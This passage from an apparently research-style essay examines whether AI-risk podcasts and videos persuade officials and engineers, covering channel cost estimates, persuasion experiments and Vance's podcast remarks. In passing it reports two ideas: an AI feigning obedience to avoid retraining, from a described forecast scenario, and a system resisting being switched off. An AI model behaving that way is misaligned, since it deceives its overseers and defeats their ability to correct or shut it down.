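Qa is the weight for the audience. A person picked at random from the world counts as 1, and most audiences should fall between 0.1 and 100, though Abramovitch would go as high as a billion for an audience consisting only of the President of the United States. Qf, for fidelity, covers how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. The average Miles video scores 1, so a video scores 0.5 if two minutes of it are worth one minute of Miles. Qm measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, from 1 down to −1. Someone who wants a pause in AI development would give a negative score to a video calling for faster development. Dividing the total by the channel's costs gives the adjusted minutes per dollar.

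For Miles's channel, for example, Abramovitch collected the views and length of every video, assumed that people watched 33% of each, and got 31.6 million viewer-minutes. He guessed that the channel cost $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million, which gives about 32 minutes per dollar. He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and the other two factors a weight of 1, so the final figure is about 380.

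Miles then saw the work and sent corrections. His own records showed 46.4 million minutes of viewing, and he thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants. He added that most people had watched him on Computerphile, where he estimated another 97 million minutes.

| Figures used for Miles | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar | With the weight of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's first estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 380 |
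| Miles's recorded watch time | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 | 560 |
| The same, counting only grants | 46.4 million | $300,000 | 155 | 1,900 |
| With Computerphile added | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 | 5,700 |

The last figure is fifteen times the first, even though opinions of the videos haven't changed. Chen defended the higher cost because it was meant to include the money Miles could have earned elsewhere. That seems fair, since a channel shouldn't look cheap just because its owner worked for free. The bottom row leaves out whatever Computerphile spent on production. On the other hand, some of Miles's grants paid for other projects. A donor deciding whether to fund Miles would learn more from debating these items than from the final number.

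The estimates for podcasts depend heavily on the assumption that people watch 33% of each one. Trazzi told Abramovitch that people watched about 40% of a good twelve-minute video of his, but only 12% of his most viewed podcasts. He also found that the spreadsheet listed 17 million views for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, but that was the total for the institute's whole channel. The podcast alone had about 1 million views and cost an estimated $500,000.

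Suppose the institute's episodes average ninety minutes. If viewers watch 33% of each one on average, a million views produce 29.7 million viewer-minutes, or 59 per dollar. At 12%, they produce 10.8 million, or 22 per dollar. With the overall quality weight of 2.4 that Abramovitch gave The Cognitive Revolution, the podcast's figure falls from about 143 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar to 52. He thought good channels produced between 150 and 300, so changing one assumption about how soon people stop watching can move a podcast from almost good to poor. For comparison, he calculated that paying people the world's average wage to watch videos would buy ten unadjusted minutes per dollar.

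Even so, 12% of ninety minutes is nearly eleven minutes, slightly longer than the average view of AI in Context's first video. Abramovitch used real watch time instead of the 33% when creators sent it to him, so the error affects only some channels, which makes the ranking harder to trust. YouTube's figures also leave out people who use podcast apps. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, said that listeners to the audio version were more engaged, but Abramovitch had not yet counted them, so an official who listens while driving to work would not appear in his figures.

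### Minutes and influence

The formula's sharpest critics doubt that it should count minutes. One commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a charity hands out, when donors care about how many cases of malaria it prevents. A high count may come from people who played a video in the background while they cooked dinner.

Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, proposed counting what viewers do. His example is Siliconversations, a small channel that was missing from the ranking. In May 2025 it released a video made solely to get people to email their representatives about AI through a ControlAI tool. The video got at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every forty views. A video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI got about eighteen times as many views but, as far as Trazzi could learn from the people involved,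 led to far fewer emails.

Emails are an appealing measure because they reach the offices of people with power. But a channel can increase the number by asking for them relentlessly, as Siliconversations did, and viewers who send one may have already agreed with the video. Trazzi admits that counting emails could be short-sighted. A count taken in the month after each video would miss someone who changes career after three years of watching.

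Another dispute is whether every minute watched is worth the same. Michael Dickens, a commenter, suspected that a person's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. He ranked the channels again by views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, six times as many as AI in Context, which came second. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last acted because of a one-minute video. He would rather have five or six million people watch for an hour than a hundred million watch for two minutes. But his formula counts just 3.3 million people watching for an hour as equal to the hundred million, so by his own judgement it favours long videos somewhat too much.

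For a study of officials and engineers, the audience weight is the most important part of the formula and has the least support. Abramovitch gave Miles a high weight because of the poll and the three careers. Trazzi objected that even if people in AI safety tend to have watched Miles, it doesn't follow that people who watch Miles tend to be potential AI safety researchers. Most of his viewers could be teenagers who like computers and will never work on AI. Abramovitch would reply that he wants to reach some of those teenagers, because many come from Computerphile and enjoy difficult technical problems. This is plausible, but it means the formula relies on a guess about the influence it is supposed to measure.

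The weight can also overwhelm everything else. If the President's weight were a billion, one minute of his attention would count for more than all the minutes ever spent on Miles's channel, which come to about 557 million after applying the weight of 12. A channel's rank would then depend on whether the President had seen it, even though few people would object to counting him more than most viewers. YouTube's view counts can't show whether he has.

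This makes it odd that Abramovitch left out Patel, whose known fans, as Chen pointed out, include heads of state and of large companies. A commenter noted that the weights were designed for such a case. Patel could have had a high score for audience and a low one for fidelity. Without the show that has perhaps the best claim to an elite audience, the ranking is of little use for judging which channels reach people in power.

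Abramovitch called the work a first attempt, invited people to use their own weights, and didn't think it should change funding much. It is useful as a starting point. Donors previously had little public information about what these videos cost, and several creators supplied accurate figures only because he had published wrong ones.

### Better ways to find out

A survey about particular episodes could settle much of the uncertainty about who listens in Washington. Researchers would ask a random sample of congressional staff and agency officials who work on technology which of a dozen recent interviews they had heard, for how long, and where else they had encountered the same arguments. The list would include one or two invented interviews, because some respondents may overstate what they have heard in order to seem well informed. The share who claimed to have heard the invented interviews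 would show how far to discount the other answers. Repeating the survey after a major episode would show how many new listeners it had reached and whether they had found it through a colleague, a newsletter or a clip.

Podcast hosts could measure part of this audience without surveying anyone. Their servers record the internet address from which each download comes, and large institutions such as Congress use known ranges of addresses. Patel or Klein could publish how many downloads of an episode came from those ranges. The count would be a minimum, because it would miss staff who listen on their own phones, probably most of them. Even so, several hundred congressional downloads of the Buchanan interview would be far better evidence of an audience in Congress than Klein's popularity among Democrats.

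It is best to ask people about their career choices early, before they have a story to tell about them. Employers and training programmes in AI safety could ask every applicant, successful or not, how they first came across the subject, what they did next, and what they would otherwise be doing. Applicants who had never heard of Miles would then be as likely to answer as his fans. AI companies could put the same questions to new engineers, including those who do not work on safety. They are the majority, and none of the career surveys has tried to reach them.

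## Whether listening changes what people believe

Aides and engineers choose which interviews they hear, so those who listened may have differed from non-listeners beforehand. Knowing who listened therefore does not show whether an interview changed their minds. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people at random to listen or not. The groups should be alike at the start, so a later difference in their beliefs probably comes from the programme.

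Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether a long interview about AI risk changes what officials believe. Researchers have tested short videos, headlines, written arguments and computer-generated podcasts, mostly on the general public. The most thorough study of online creators was about party politics, but it lasted long enough to resemble the way people follow a show.

### Five months of following creators

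For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, they encouraged most participants to follow five creators whom the participants did not already follow. They randomly assigned which kind of creator each person got.

Some participants were assigned progressive creators who mostly avoided politics and made videos about topics such as food, fashion or celebrities. Fellowships from the Better Internet Initiative (BII) paid each of these creators to make about ten non-partisan videos on climate, health, democracy or the economy. Other participants were assigned progressive creators who covered politics most of the time, often as open partisans. A placebo group followed creators who didn't cover politics. Another group received progressive messages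 by email and text every two weeks, and a control group received nothing.

People who agree to follow a creator may never watch the videos, so the researchers also varied the incentive. Some participants got only a recommendation, and some got a dollar for each creator they followed. Others could earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about non-political details in the videos, so that the quizzes themselves would not teach politics. Only the quizzes greatly increased viewing. The main results come from the people who took them, who watched 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group.

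Followers of both kinds of progressive creator ended up about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of the placebo group on policy, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to the left of about 54% of it. The gap was widest just before the election and had narrowed by January. Even then, these participants' donations favoured liberal causes over conservative ones by about ten percentage points more than the placebo or control group's did. Those who followed the political creators were also several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. The creators did not make people more likely to vote or protest.

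Part of the gap on policy came from the placebo group, which became more conservative. The researchers think this was because its members spent more time on social media when right-leaning content was popular there. The donation result is more convincing because it also holds when the comparison is with people who weren't encouraged to watch anything. Some of the researchers manage the BII, but those who do had no access to the data, and the team registered its analysis in advance.

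The mostly apolitical creators had about the same total effect as the political ones but posted far fewer political videos, roughly 23 per creator compared with 148. About 20% of the apolitical creators' videos were political, compared with 77% for the political creators, who also posted more often. If the total effects were equal, each political video by a mostly apolitical creator had about six times the effect of one by a political creator.

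Chmel and colleagues attribute this to trust. Participants found the mostly apolitical creators more informative and trustworthy, and those who felt close to the creators they followed were persuaded most. This parasocial trust seems to have formed within a few months.

Other explanations are possible. The first few political videos may have most of the effect, whoever makes them, in which case the political creators' later videos added little and lowered their average effect. The BII also had its videos fact-checked and kept them non-partisan, which may have made them more persuasive. The researchers randomly assigned which creators participants followed, but not which ones they trusted. To isolate the effect of trust, they would have needed both kinds of creator to post the same videos.

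If trust is the explanation, a science channel like Hank Green's might persuade more people per minute about AI than a channel that covers only AI. The videos in the experiment were mostly one to five minutes long. The researchers also offered participants information about creators who made podcasts and other long programmes, without paying anyone to watch them. Only 39% asked for the information and hardly anyone went on to watch, so the experiment provides little evidence about three-hour interviews.

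### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Apart from the audience, the event was much like a podcast interview. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand, such as that language models might understand human values better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human data.

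Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked audience members before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. About 180 attended, and 89 answered both times. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints.

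The medians exaggerate the change, because a median of ranges can only move in whole steps. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times. How much people changed their estimates depended on how much they already knew about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
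|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The well-informed more likely kept their estimates because they had heard Soares's arguments before than because they were already near the top of the scale. Before the event, people at every level of familiarity gave similar estimates. The last row is two people out of ten, too few to show that experts become less worried. People also rated their own familiarity, and only after the event, when they may have judged their earlier knowledge differently.

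After an hour, newcomers were also more confident in their own estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Specialists disagree widely on the question. In the 2023 survey from which Kestin and Soares adapted it, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5%, though that version did not assume unimpeded development.

The study has no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed without Soares. Some of the 89 people would have switched ranges even after a talk about something else, because they were hesitating between two or kept thinking about the question. But hesitation should produce about as many falls as rises, and the split was 29 to 6, so the event probably did change some minds. A bigger worry is that people who have just spent an hour with a speaker may give the answer he would like, even anonymously. Forty people also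 answered only the first survey, and if they were the least impressed, the results would overstate how much the audience was persuaded.

The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who attend such a talk may be unusually open to its argument, or may have already absorbed most of it. The six points could therefore overstate or understate the effect on other people, such as an aide whose boss has told them to listen to an interview.

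The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, had earlier used the same method to test media coverage of AI risk. It asked people to rate how worried they were from 0 to 10, before and after seeing the coverage. Those tests also had no control group.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a common complaint about interviews on extinction, that they distract people from harms AI is already doing. In three online experiments, 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more anyway. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press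 release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

The experiments used large samples and randomly assigned what participants saw, so they provide some of the best evidence on any AI risk message. But participants could be concerned about two things at once without giving anything up. A subcommittee with time for one more hearing has to choose between them, as does a foundation with a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, similarly argues that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. AlgorithmWatch's complaint was about policymakers, so showing headlines to the public can't settle it. A better test would have congressional staff divide a hundred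 hours of work among several AI problems after hearing a warning about one of them.

Some campaigners think extinction is the wrong subject for another reason. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about it have failed to produce lasting public action. They say people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. This may be true, and the creators in the 2024 experiment also changed opinions without getting anyone to march or vote. But these campaigners want to mobilise the public, whereas an aide who already works on technology policy can act on a new belief without joining a movement.

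### Audio, and the person speaking

Podcasts may persuade people through their format, what the guests say, or listeners' trust in the host. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, come close to testing the format alone. They gave 483 Americans a page of search results and a podcast about a disputed claim, such as that abortion should be legal or that obesity is a disease. NotebookLM, a Google tool, had generated the podcast from the same kind of material as the search results. The researchers randomly chose which source came first and whether the sources supported the claim, opposed it or gave both sides. Participants gave their opinion on a seven-point scale before, between and after the two sources.

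Wang and colleagues report that people who started with the podcast changed their attitudes more than people who started with the search results. They describe the effect as small, about 0.1 standard deviations, but it may not be an effect at all. The coefficient they rely on measures how far apart the two groups were before anyone had heard or read anything. The terms that compare how much the groups changed were not statistically significant. Nearly equal shares of the two groups also ended with the opinion they began with, about 41.6% of those who started with the podcast and 41.2% of those who started with the search results.

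The slant of the podcast may have mattered more. People who began with a podcast supporting the claim moved 0.64 points further towards it than people who began with a balanced podcast. This was one of eight such comparisons and only just reached significance, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. An earlier study that the researchers cite compared AI-generated podcasts directly with search results and found no significant difference in how much they changed attitudes.

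Audio alone, then, doesn't seem to make a message more persuasive. But the synthetic presenters were unfamiliar to their listeners, so the experiment can't show how much a familiar host adds.

Rush Limbaugh, a conservative talk radio host, broadcast nationally for three hours every weekday from 1988 until his death in 2021. In *Competing for Attention*, Amarasinghe and Raschky (2022) studied how he affected elections. They could not assign listeners at random, and people could receive his show almost everywhere, so they looked at how much competition he had. Some counties pick up stray signals from FM stations that serve their neighbours. Which counties receive these signals is largely accidental, and people in counties with fewer of them have fewer alternatives to Limbaugh.

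Donald Trump did better in counties where Limbaugh had less of this accidental competition. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a Republican vote share about 2.5 percentage points higher in 2016 and 3 points higher in 2020. After the researchers controlled for geography, population, income and past voting, the differences fell to about 0.7 and 1.1 points, going by their published coefficients. Since these factors explained most of the original gap, others that the researchers could not measure might explain some of the rest. But their measure of exposure does not predict how counties voted before the show existed, which makes it more believable that the show had some effect.

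Amarasinghe and Raschky also used a survey of political attitudes and found that in counties with more exposure to the show, Republicans called themselves more conservative and Democrats more moderate. Respondents as a whole showed no clear shift towards conservatism. Most Democrats probably never listened, so the change among Republicans is easier to attribute to the show than the change among Democrats. A podcast about AI might likewise make people who already worry about it worry more and barely affect anyone else, and a survey that averaged over all engineers could miss this.

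Viewers' responses also seem to depend on who is speaking. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a copy of TikTok and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds contained videos by influencers who praise China, some contained videos by Chinese state media, and some contained neither. The influencers' videos improved people's opinion of China, but the state media videos worsened it, although the researchers had expected both to improve it.

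The videos differed in content as well as in who made them, and Incerti and colleagues think both mattered. Still, the backlash suggests that viewers may resist a message when they recognise whose interests it serves. If so, OpenAI might benefit less from owning TBPN than from an independent creator who agreed with it, unless TBPN's audience stops noticing who owns the show.

### How long the effects last

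Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes. The main exception is the study of creators, which surveyed people again in January, shortly after the quizzes ended. The differences in policy views had shrunk since October, but it is hard to tell whether persuasion was wearing off or people cared less about politics after the election. Participants kept watching their creators after the payments stopped. Podcast subscribers also keep listening, so if the effect of one episode fades, the next may renew it.

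There is even less evidence on whether listening changes beliefs about AI risk. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience only on the night, so their results can't show whether anyone was still more worried a week later. This matters for legislation because an aide may hear an interview in March and not have to advise on a bill until November.

Worry and knowledge may also fade at different rates. Within a month, an aide might be no more worried than before listening but still remember the argument about loss of control and use it when a bill came up. A follow-up survey that measured only p(doom) would miss this lasting effect, so researchers should also ask people to explain the argument.

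### Whether officials and engineers respond like everyone else

The closest thing to an experiment on an AI elite used written arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with professional experience or graduate training in machine learning, many of whom had written research papers. About two-thirds were academic researchers and a sixth worked in industry. Participants rated nine statements, such as that AI will never have goals of its own or that people can always switch off a misbehaving system.

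Each person then read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings: one by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies; and an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, a WIRED article that did not mention extinction, served as a comparison. Afterwards, people rated the same statements again.

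Readers' concern rose slightly, but no passage had a statistically significant effect, and readers reacted much the same to Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario as to the WIRED article. Field thinks the passages had little effect because experts hold one of two settled views, that AI is a tool people can control or that it is an agent they can't, and a few paragraphs won't change their minds. Some readers argued back, including one who dismissed a passage as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

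But the experiment was too small to show that experts resist persuasion. Only 87 people continued past the reading to the final part, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, the experiment would usually miss any effect smaller than about half a standard deviation, even if people's first ratings predicted their second ones very closely. The political creators' effect on young Americans was a fifth of that, so Field would probably not have noticed if experts had responded just as much. Only about one in ten of the people he contacted took part, and people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer.

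At Harvard, too, the people who called themselves experts hardly changed their views, but they were familiar with arguments about AI risk. Most of Field's experts were familiar with machine learning, but 63% of them had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the argument that a system with almost any goal will try to stay switched on. A skilled engineer may therefore be new to arguments about AI risk. Newcomers changed their views most at Harvard, so an interview might still persuade such engineers. Field found that people who knew concepts like instrumental convergence were more worried about catastrophe, and he suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The worry could also come first, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject.

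Many congressional staff were new to AI risk when Orpheus met them in 2023, but by 2026 members of Congress were raising it themselves. If the Harvard pattern holds for them, an interview could have changed more minds in Congress in 2023 than an equally good one would today. By the same pattern, Patel's most loyal listeners may be among the people his next episode on AI risk is least likely to influence.

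Officials also hear opposing views, and an aide who listens to Christiano may meet an industry lobbyist the next day. Rival messages do not always cancel a programme's effect, since the creators in the 2024 experiment competed with a presidential campaign and still had one. But their followers, unlike officials, did not have professional lobbyists visiting them in person.

Participants in that experiment could also change their minds about policy without giving anything up. An engineer who decides that their employer is endangering everyone may feel obliged to give up a good salary and shares, and so has a reason to look for flaws in the argument. People with something at stake may also listen more carefully, which would make the quality of the argument matter more. In Wang and colleagues' study, people who enjoy thinking hard reacted no differently from anyone else, although the study may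 have been too small to detect a difference.

The source probably matters more to engineers than to the public. Vael Gates, who interviewed about a hundred AI experts in 2022, found that they preferred technical material by machine learning researchers, according to Field. Greenblatt's argument with Patel about training runs is closer to such material than any of Field's passages, and much longer. It might persuade engineers better, but nobody has tested it.

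Chmel and colleagues suspect that their estimates are too low, because people who choose a creator feel closer to that creator than people who are paid to follow one. This would apply to engineers who have listened to Patel for years. But people who choose a show are also more likely to agree with it already, and they may pay less attention because few of them face a quiz with $20 at stake. Prior agreement and lower attention would reduce the effect, and the existing experiments do not show whether they outweigh the closeness.

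### What a small effect could amount to

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations sounds negligible, and for most people it would be. It could still matter if some listeners are close to the point where they would do something. Suppose that:

- 3,000 people whose work affects AI hear an interview about loss of control;
- 10% of them, or 300, are already worried enough to press their employer for stronger safeguards;
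- their levels of worry follow a bell curve;
- the interview raises everyone's worry by 0.1 standard deviations, which is generous, since the creators needed months to have that effect.

The share above the threshold then rises from 10% to 11.9%, or from 300 people to 356. The other rows change one or two assumptions.

| What happens | People who would act | Added by the interview |
|---|---|---|
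| Everyone moves and the effect lasts | 356 | 56 |
| Four-fifths of the effect fades before a decision comes up | 311 | 11 |
| 2,000 listeners know the arguments already and don't move | 319 | 19 |
| 2,000 don't move, and four-fifths of the effect on the rest fades | 304 | 4 |
| Half become more worried and half less, by 0.1 each | 303 | 3 |

If one listener in twenty works in Congress, the interview in the first row would add about three people there. That is almost as many as the four allies Orpheus found in more than fifty meetings, and would be a good result for one interview. In the last two rows, the interview would probably add nobody in Congress. The average effect on the people who move is the same in the first and third rows, so a donor could not learn from a study of newcomers alone which of the two to expect.

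### An experiment on the people who decide

Researchers could test whether listening changes beliefs by randomly assigning congressional staff, agency officials and AI engineers to four groups. The first would hear a long interview with someone who argues that AI could escape human control. The second would read the transcript of that interview, to show whether hearing the voices matters. The third would hear an equally long interview with a well-informed sceptic, and the fourth would hear an interview on an unrelated subject. Each group should include both people who already follow the host and people who don't, to show whether familiarity makes a difference.

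Getting busy people to listen for three hours would be difficult. Quizzes with cash prizes worked for the creators' followers, and Chmel and colleagues mention that other researchers used similar payments to get people in South Africa to listen to fact-checking podcasts. Gift rules might prohibit such payments to congressional staff, but their offices could count the interview as training. The researchers would have to compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who stopped listening after ten minutes. Otherwise the comparison would leave out the less interested people, and selection would bias the result again.

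A different organisation should ask the questions, so that people don't connect them with the interview and try to please its makers. It would ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is, and ask them to explain the argument for and against and to divide a fixed number of working hours among AI problems. It would also record what they do, such as requesting a briefing. It should ask the questions a week later, then again after three months and after a year.

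Congress is too small for this experiment to detect a very weak effect. To have a good chance of finding a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 1,570 people in each, or about 560 if earlier answers closely predict later ones. If each of the 535 members of Congress sent one aide and the researchers used only two groups, they could reliably detect an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations. There are many more engineers, so the full version with four groups could start with them. The version for Congress could keep only the interview about loss of control and the unrelated interview.

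## Whether episodes change what policymakers say and do

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the best evidence comes from individual cases. An official may have heard an episode, cited it, repeated its argument or acted on it. These don't always happen in that order. A senator can cite an interview that only an aide has heard, or repeat its argument after reading it in a newspaper. Action matters most for policy but is the hardest to trace to an episode, because officials usually have several reasons for what they do.

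### Vance and AI 2027

On 15 May 2025 the New York Times released Ross Douthat's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*. Four days later Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance at the American embassy in Rome for the same podcast, Interesting Times. They talked about AI for several minutes, and Kokotajlo's forecast came up.

In Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Kokotajlo describes the scenario, in which AI companies automate programming and then AI research. They may lose control of the resulting AI because they can't tell whether it is obedient or only pretending to be so that it won't be retrained. Neither the United States nor China stops, because a country that held its superintelligence back for a year would fall far behind in wealth and weapons and might lose its nuclear deterrent. Kokotajlo stresses that this is a forecast, not a recommendation.

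Near the end of *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), Vance says that he has read the paper by Kokotajlo, an earlier guest of Douthat's, and adds, "I didn't listen to that podcast." The machine-made transcript doesn't label the speakers, but this must be Vance, since Douthat had conducted the earlier interview. Douthat had also read the paper before that interview, and told Kokotajlo that he spent about two hours thinking dark thoughts when it first came out.

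If Vance had not mentioned this, anyone going by the dates alone would probably have credited the episode. The Times released the interview on a Thursday, and by Monday the vice president was discussing its subject with the same host.

The episode may still have influenced what Douthat asked. He told Vance that his last guest had been predicting imminent doom, and asked how much Vance worried about the downsides of AI, even those well short of an apocalypse. He also asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Kokotajlo had described the same rivalry as the reason governments would continue towards disaster.

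He was more relaxed about jobs. He said that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work, and that AI might let truck drivers sleep more and spend less time staring at a highway. He worried more about teenagers who preferred chatbots to each other, and about waking up in a world with no cybersecurity. He thought the American government was not equipped to provide moral leadership on AI and hoped that the new Pope, Leo XIV, would.

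There is no sign that Kokotajlo changed Vance's general view. In *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, Sunil (2026) recalls that Vance compared AI to the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette on a visit to Paris earlier in 2025. Vance said both were dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones. In Rome he was still hopeful about the economy and worried about misuse. He said nothing that could only have come from the podcast interview, such as Douthat's objection to Kokotajlo that robot factories would still need land and supply chains.

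Policy didn't move towards a pause either. The administration published its AI plan two months after the interview. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (June 2026) still found it unclear how Vance's views might turn into policy.

Pope Leo did take up the subject. In May 2026 Renée DiResta of Lawfare, which covers law and national security, discussed his new encyclical on AI with the newsletter writer Christopher Hale. But Leo had said he was thinking about AI before Vance spoke to Douthat. Vance had also met Leo earlier that day, and told Douthat they had talked about technology and young people. If Vance influenced the encyclical, he probably did so in that meeting.

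The interview had a clearer effect on commentators. City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, quoted Vance's remarks on jobs the next month in an article supporting self-driving trucks. In Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, Matthew Yglesias used the same remarks as evidence that Vance had not thought the subject through. He pointed out that the number of bank tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half, and that the savings from self-driving trucks would come from getting rid of the drivers. He thought Vance was appealing to technology investors and executives who feared regulation, but credited him with engaging with the subject at all. An aide who never heard the episode could have learned of Vance's argument from either article, though the two drew opposite conclusions about it.

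### Vance in September 2026

Sixteen months later, Vance talked about AI on two more podcasts. In early September the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford asked him about the end times. Vance replied that some AI companies gave him a sense of "really, really weird spiritual dark energy", according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). He mentioned a burial ceremony for a retired AI model and called using AI for marriage advice "kind of satanic".

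By the middle of the month Coxon had resigned and Amodei had called for a slowdown. Sunil reports that Vance told reporters he felt "a little bit weird" about so many AI companies begging for regulation, which seemed to him like a Trojan horse. Vance then went on All-In. A joke in the transcript of *Winning the AI Race* suggests he had been a guest there at least twice before. Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) quotes his advice to the companies: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." He said that if it was too late for that, they should build defences.

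He was telling companies what to do and did not propose a government pause, so this is a smaller change from "I don't know" than it sounds. He also mocked the idea of a "one-world governance structure" for AI. That ruled out one way of making a pause possible, because an international agreement of some kind is the obvious answer to his earlier worry that China would not stop when America did.

Vance's other concerns were much the same as in Rome. In 2025 he had worried about teenagers who form relationships with chatbots, and in 2026 he worried about couples who take advice from them. His fear for cybersecurity had become more specific: he complained that Anthropic's newest models could help hackers while other companies could not get the tools to defend themselves. At the end of September he dismissed the idea that AI would turn into Skynet but said that powerful models already posed serious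 cybersecurity risks, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). Douthat had used the word "Skynet" with both Kokotajlo and Vance, but congressional staff were using it in 2023, so Vance's use of it doesn't show where he got his views.

Vance told the All-In hosts that he had read everything Amodei had said in the past couple of weeks, that people he knew had vouched for Amodei's sincerity, and that he talked to technology companies. Sceptics of podcasts' influence would expect him to rely on sources like these. But Amodei had said some of those things on television, so Vance's reading may have included transcripts or reports of interviews, which could have informed him without his hearing the interviews themselves.

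The podcasts did affect which of Vance's opinions the public heard. He brought up the Antichrist with Crawford, which he would be unlikely to do at a briefing on AI regulation. On All-In he was also fairer to Amodei than he had been to the industry when speaking to reporters. He passed on his friends' view that Amodei "genuinely cares about this" and was not trying to capture the regulators, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a Trojan horse. This is a small point in favour of long conversations, because someone who heard only the remark to reporters would have thought Vance more suspicious than he was.

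### Aschenbrenner's essay and interview

Patel's interview with Aschenbrenner about *Situational Awareness*, released alongside the essay in June 2024, runs for more than four hours. The essay predicts that AI could match human researchers by about 2027, and that the American government will by then have taken charge of building superintelligence, much as it built the atomic bomb. The two discussed these ideas in the interview, including whether the state or private companies should lead.

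In September Ivanka Trump recommended the essay on X. Two weeks after her father won the election, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report. Its top recommendation was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI at least as capable as people. The commission wanted government and industry to work together but did not say how much to invest or in what.

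The commission's proposal resembled Aschenbrenner's forecast closely enough that some effective altruists blamed their own movement, which had helped form his ideas, for encouraging an arms race. Others objected that most effective altruists opposed such a race. The first group had reason to suspect that his essay had influenced the proposal, because many influential people were said to have read it, but they were still arguing from resemblance and timing. The commission could have thought of the Manhattan Project on its own, since it is the obvious comparison for anyone who wants the government to build a powerful technology quickly.

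Showing that the interview played a part is even harder. Ivanka Trump recommended the essay, and the people who saw Aschenbrenner's influence in the commission's proposal also talked about the essay. The essay and the interview came out together and share much of their content, so their effects are hard to separate. To credit the interview, researchers would need to find an idea in the commission's report that came up in the interview but not in the essay, or a commissioner who remembered listening to it.

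The essay could probably have had most of its influence on officials without the interview. An aide can copy a page of it into a memo, and Ivanka Trump could link to it in a post. Patel may have increased its readership, since some of his listeners would never have started such a long essay by someone they didn't know. One of them may have passed it to someone who passed it to Trump. That would be another example of the two-step flow, and it is plausible, but no one has traced the steps.

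Her endorsement may have mattered more than the commission's report, because Donald Trump listens to people he trusts personally. But she held no office when she posted it, and the post doesn't show that she discussed the essay with her father. The commission can only advise, so Congress would have had to create and fund the programme. In 2026 private companies were still building the most advanced models.

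By June 2025 the comparison had reached a congressional hearing. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from New York, said that the first country to build superintelligence would probably set the rules for the rest of the world, and asked a witness about "the Manhattan Project framing". Torres could have got the idea from the essay, the interview, the commission or the many articles about all three, so his remarks are weak evidence for the influence of any one of them.

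### What members of Congress cite

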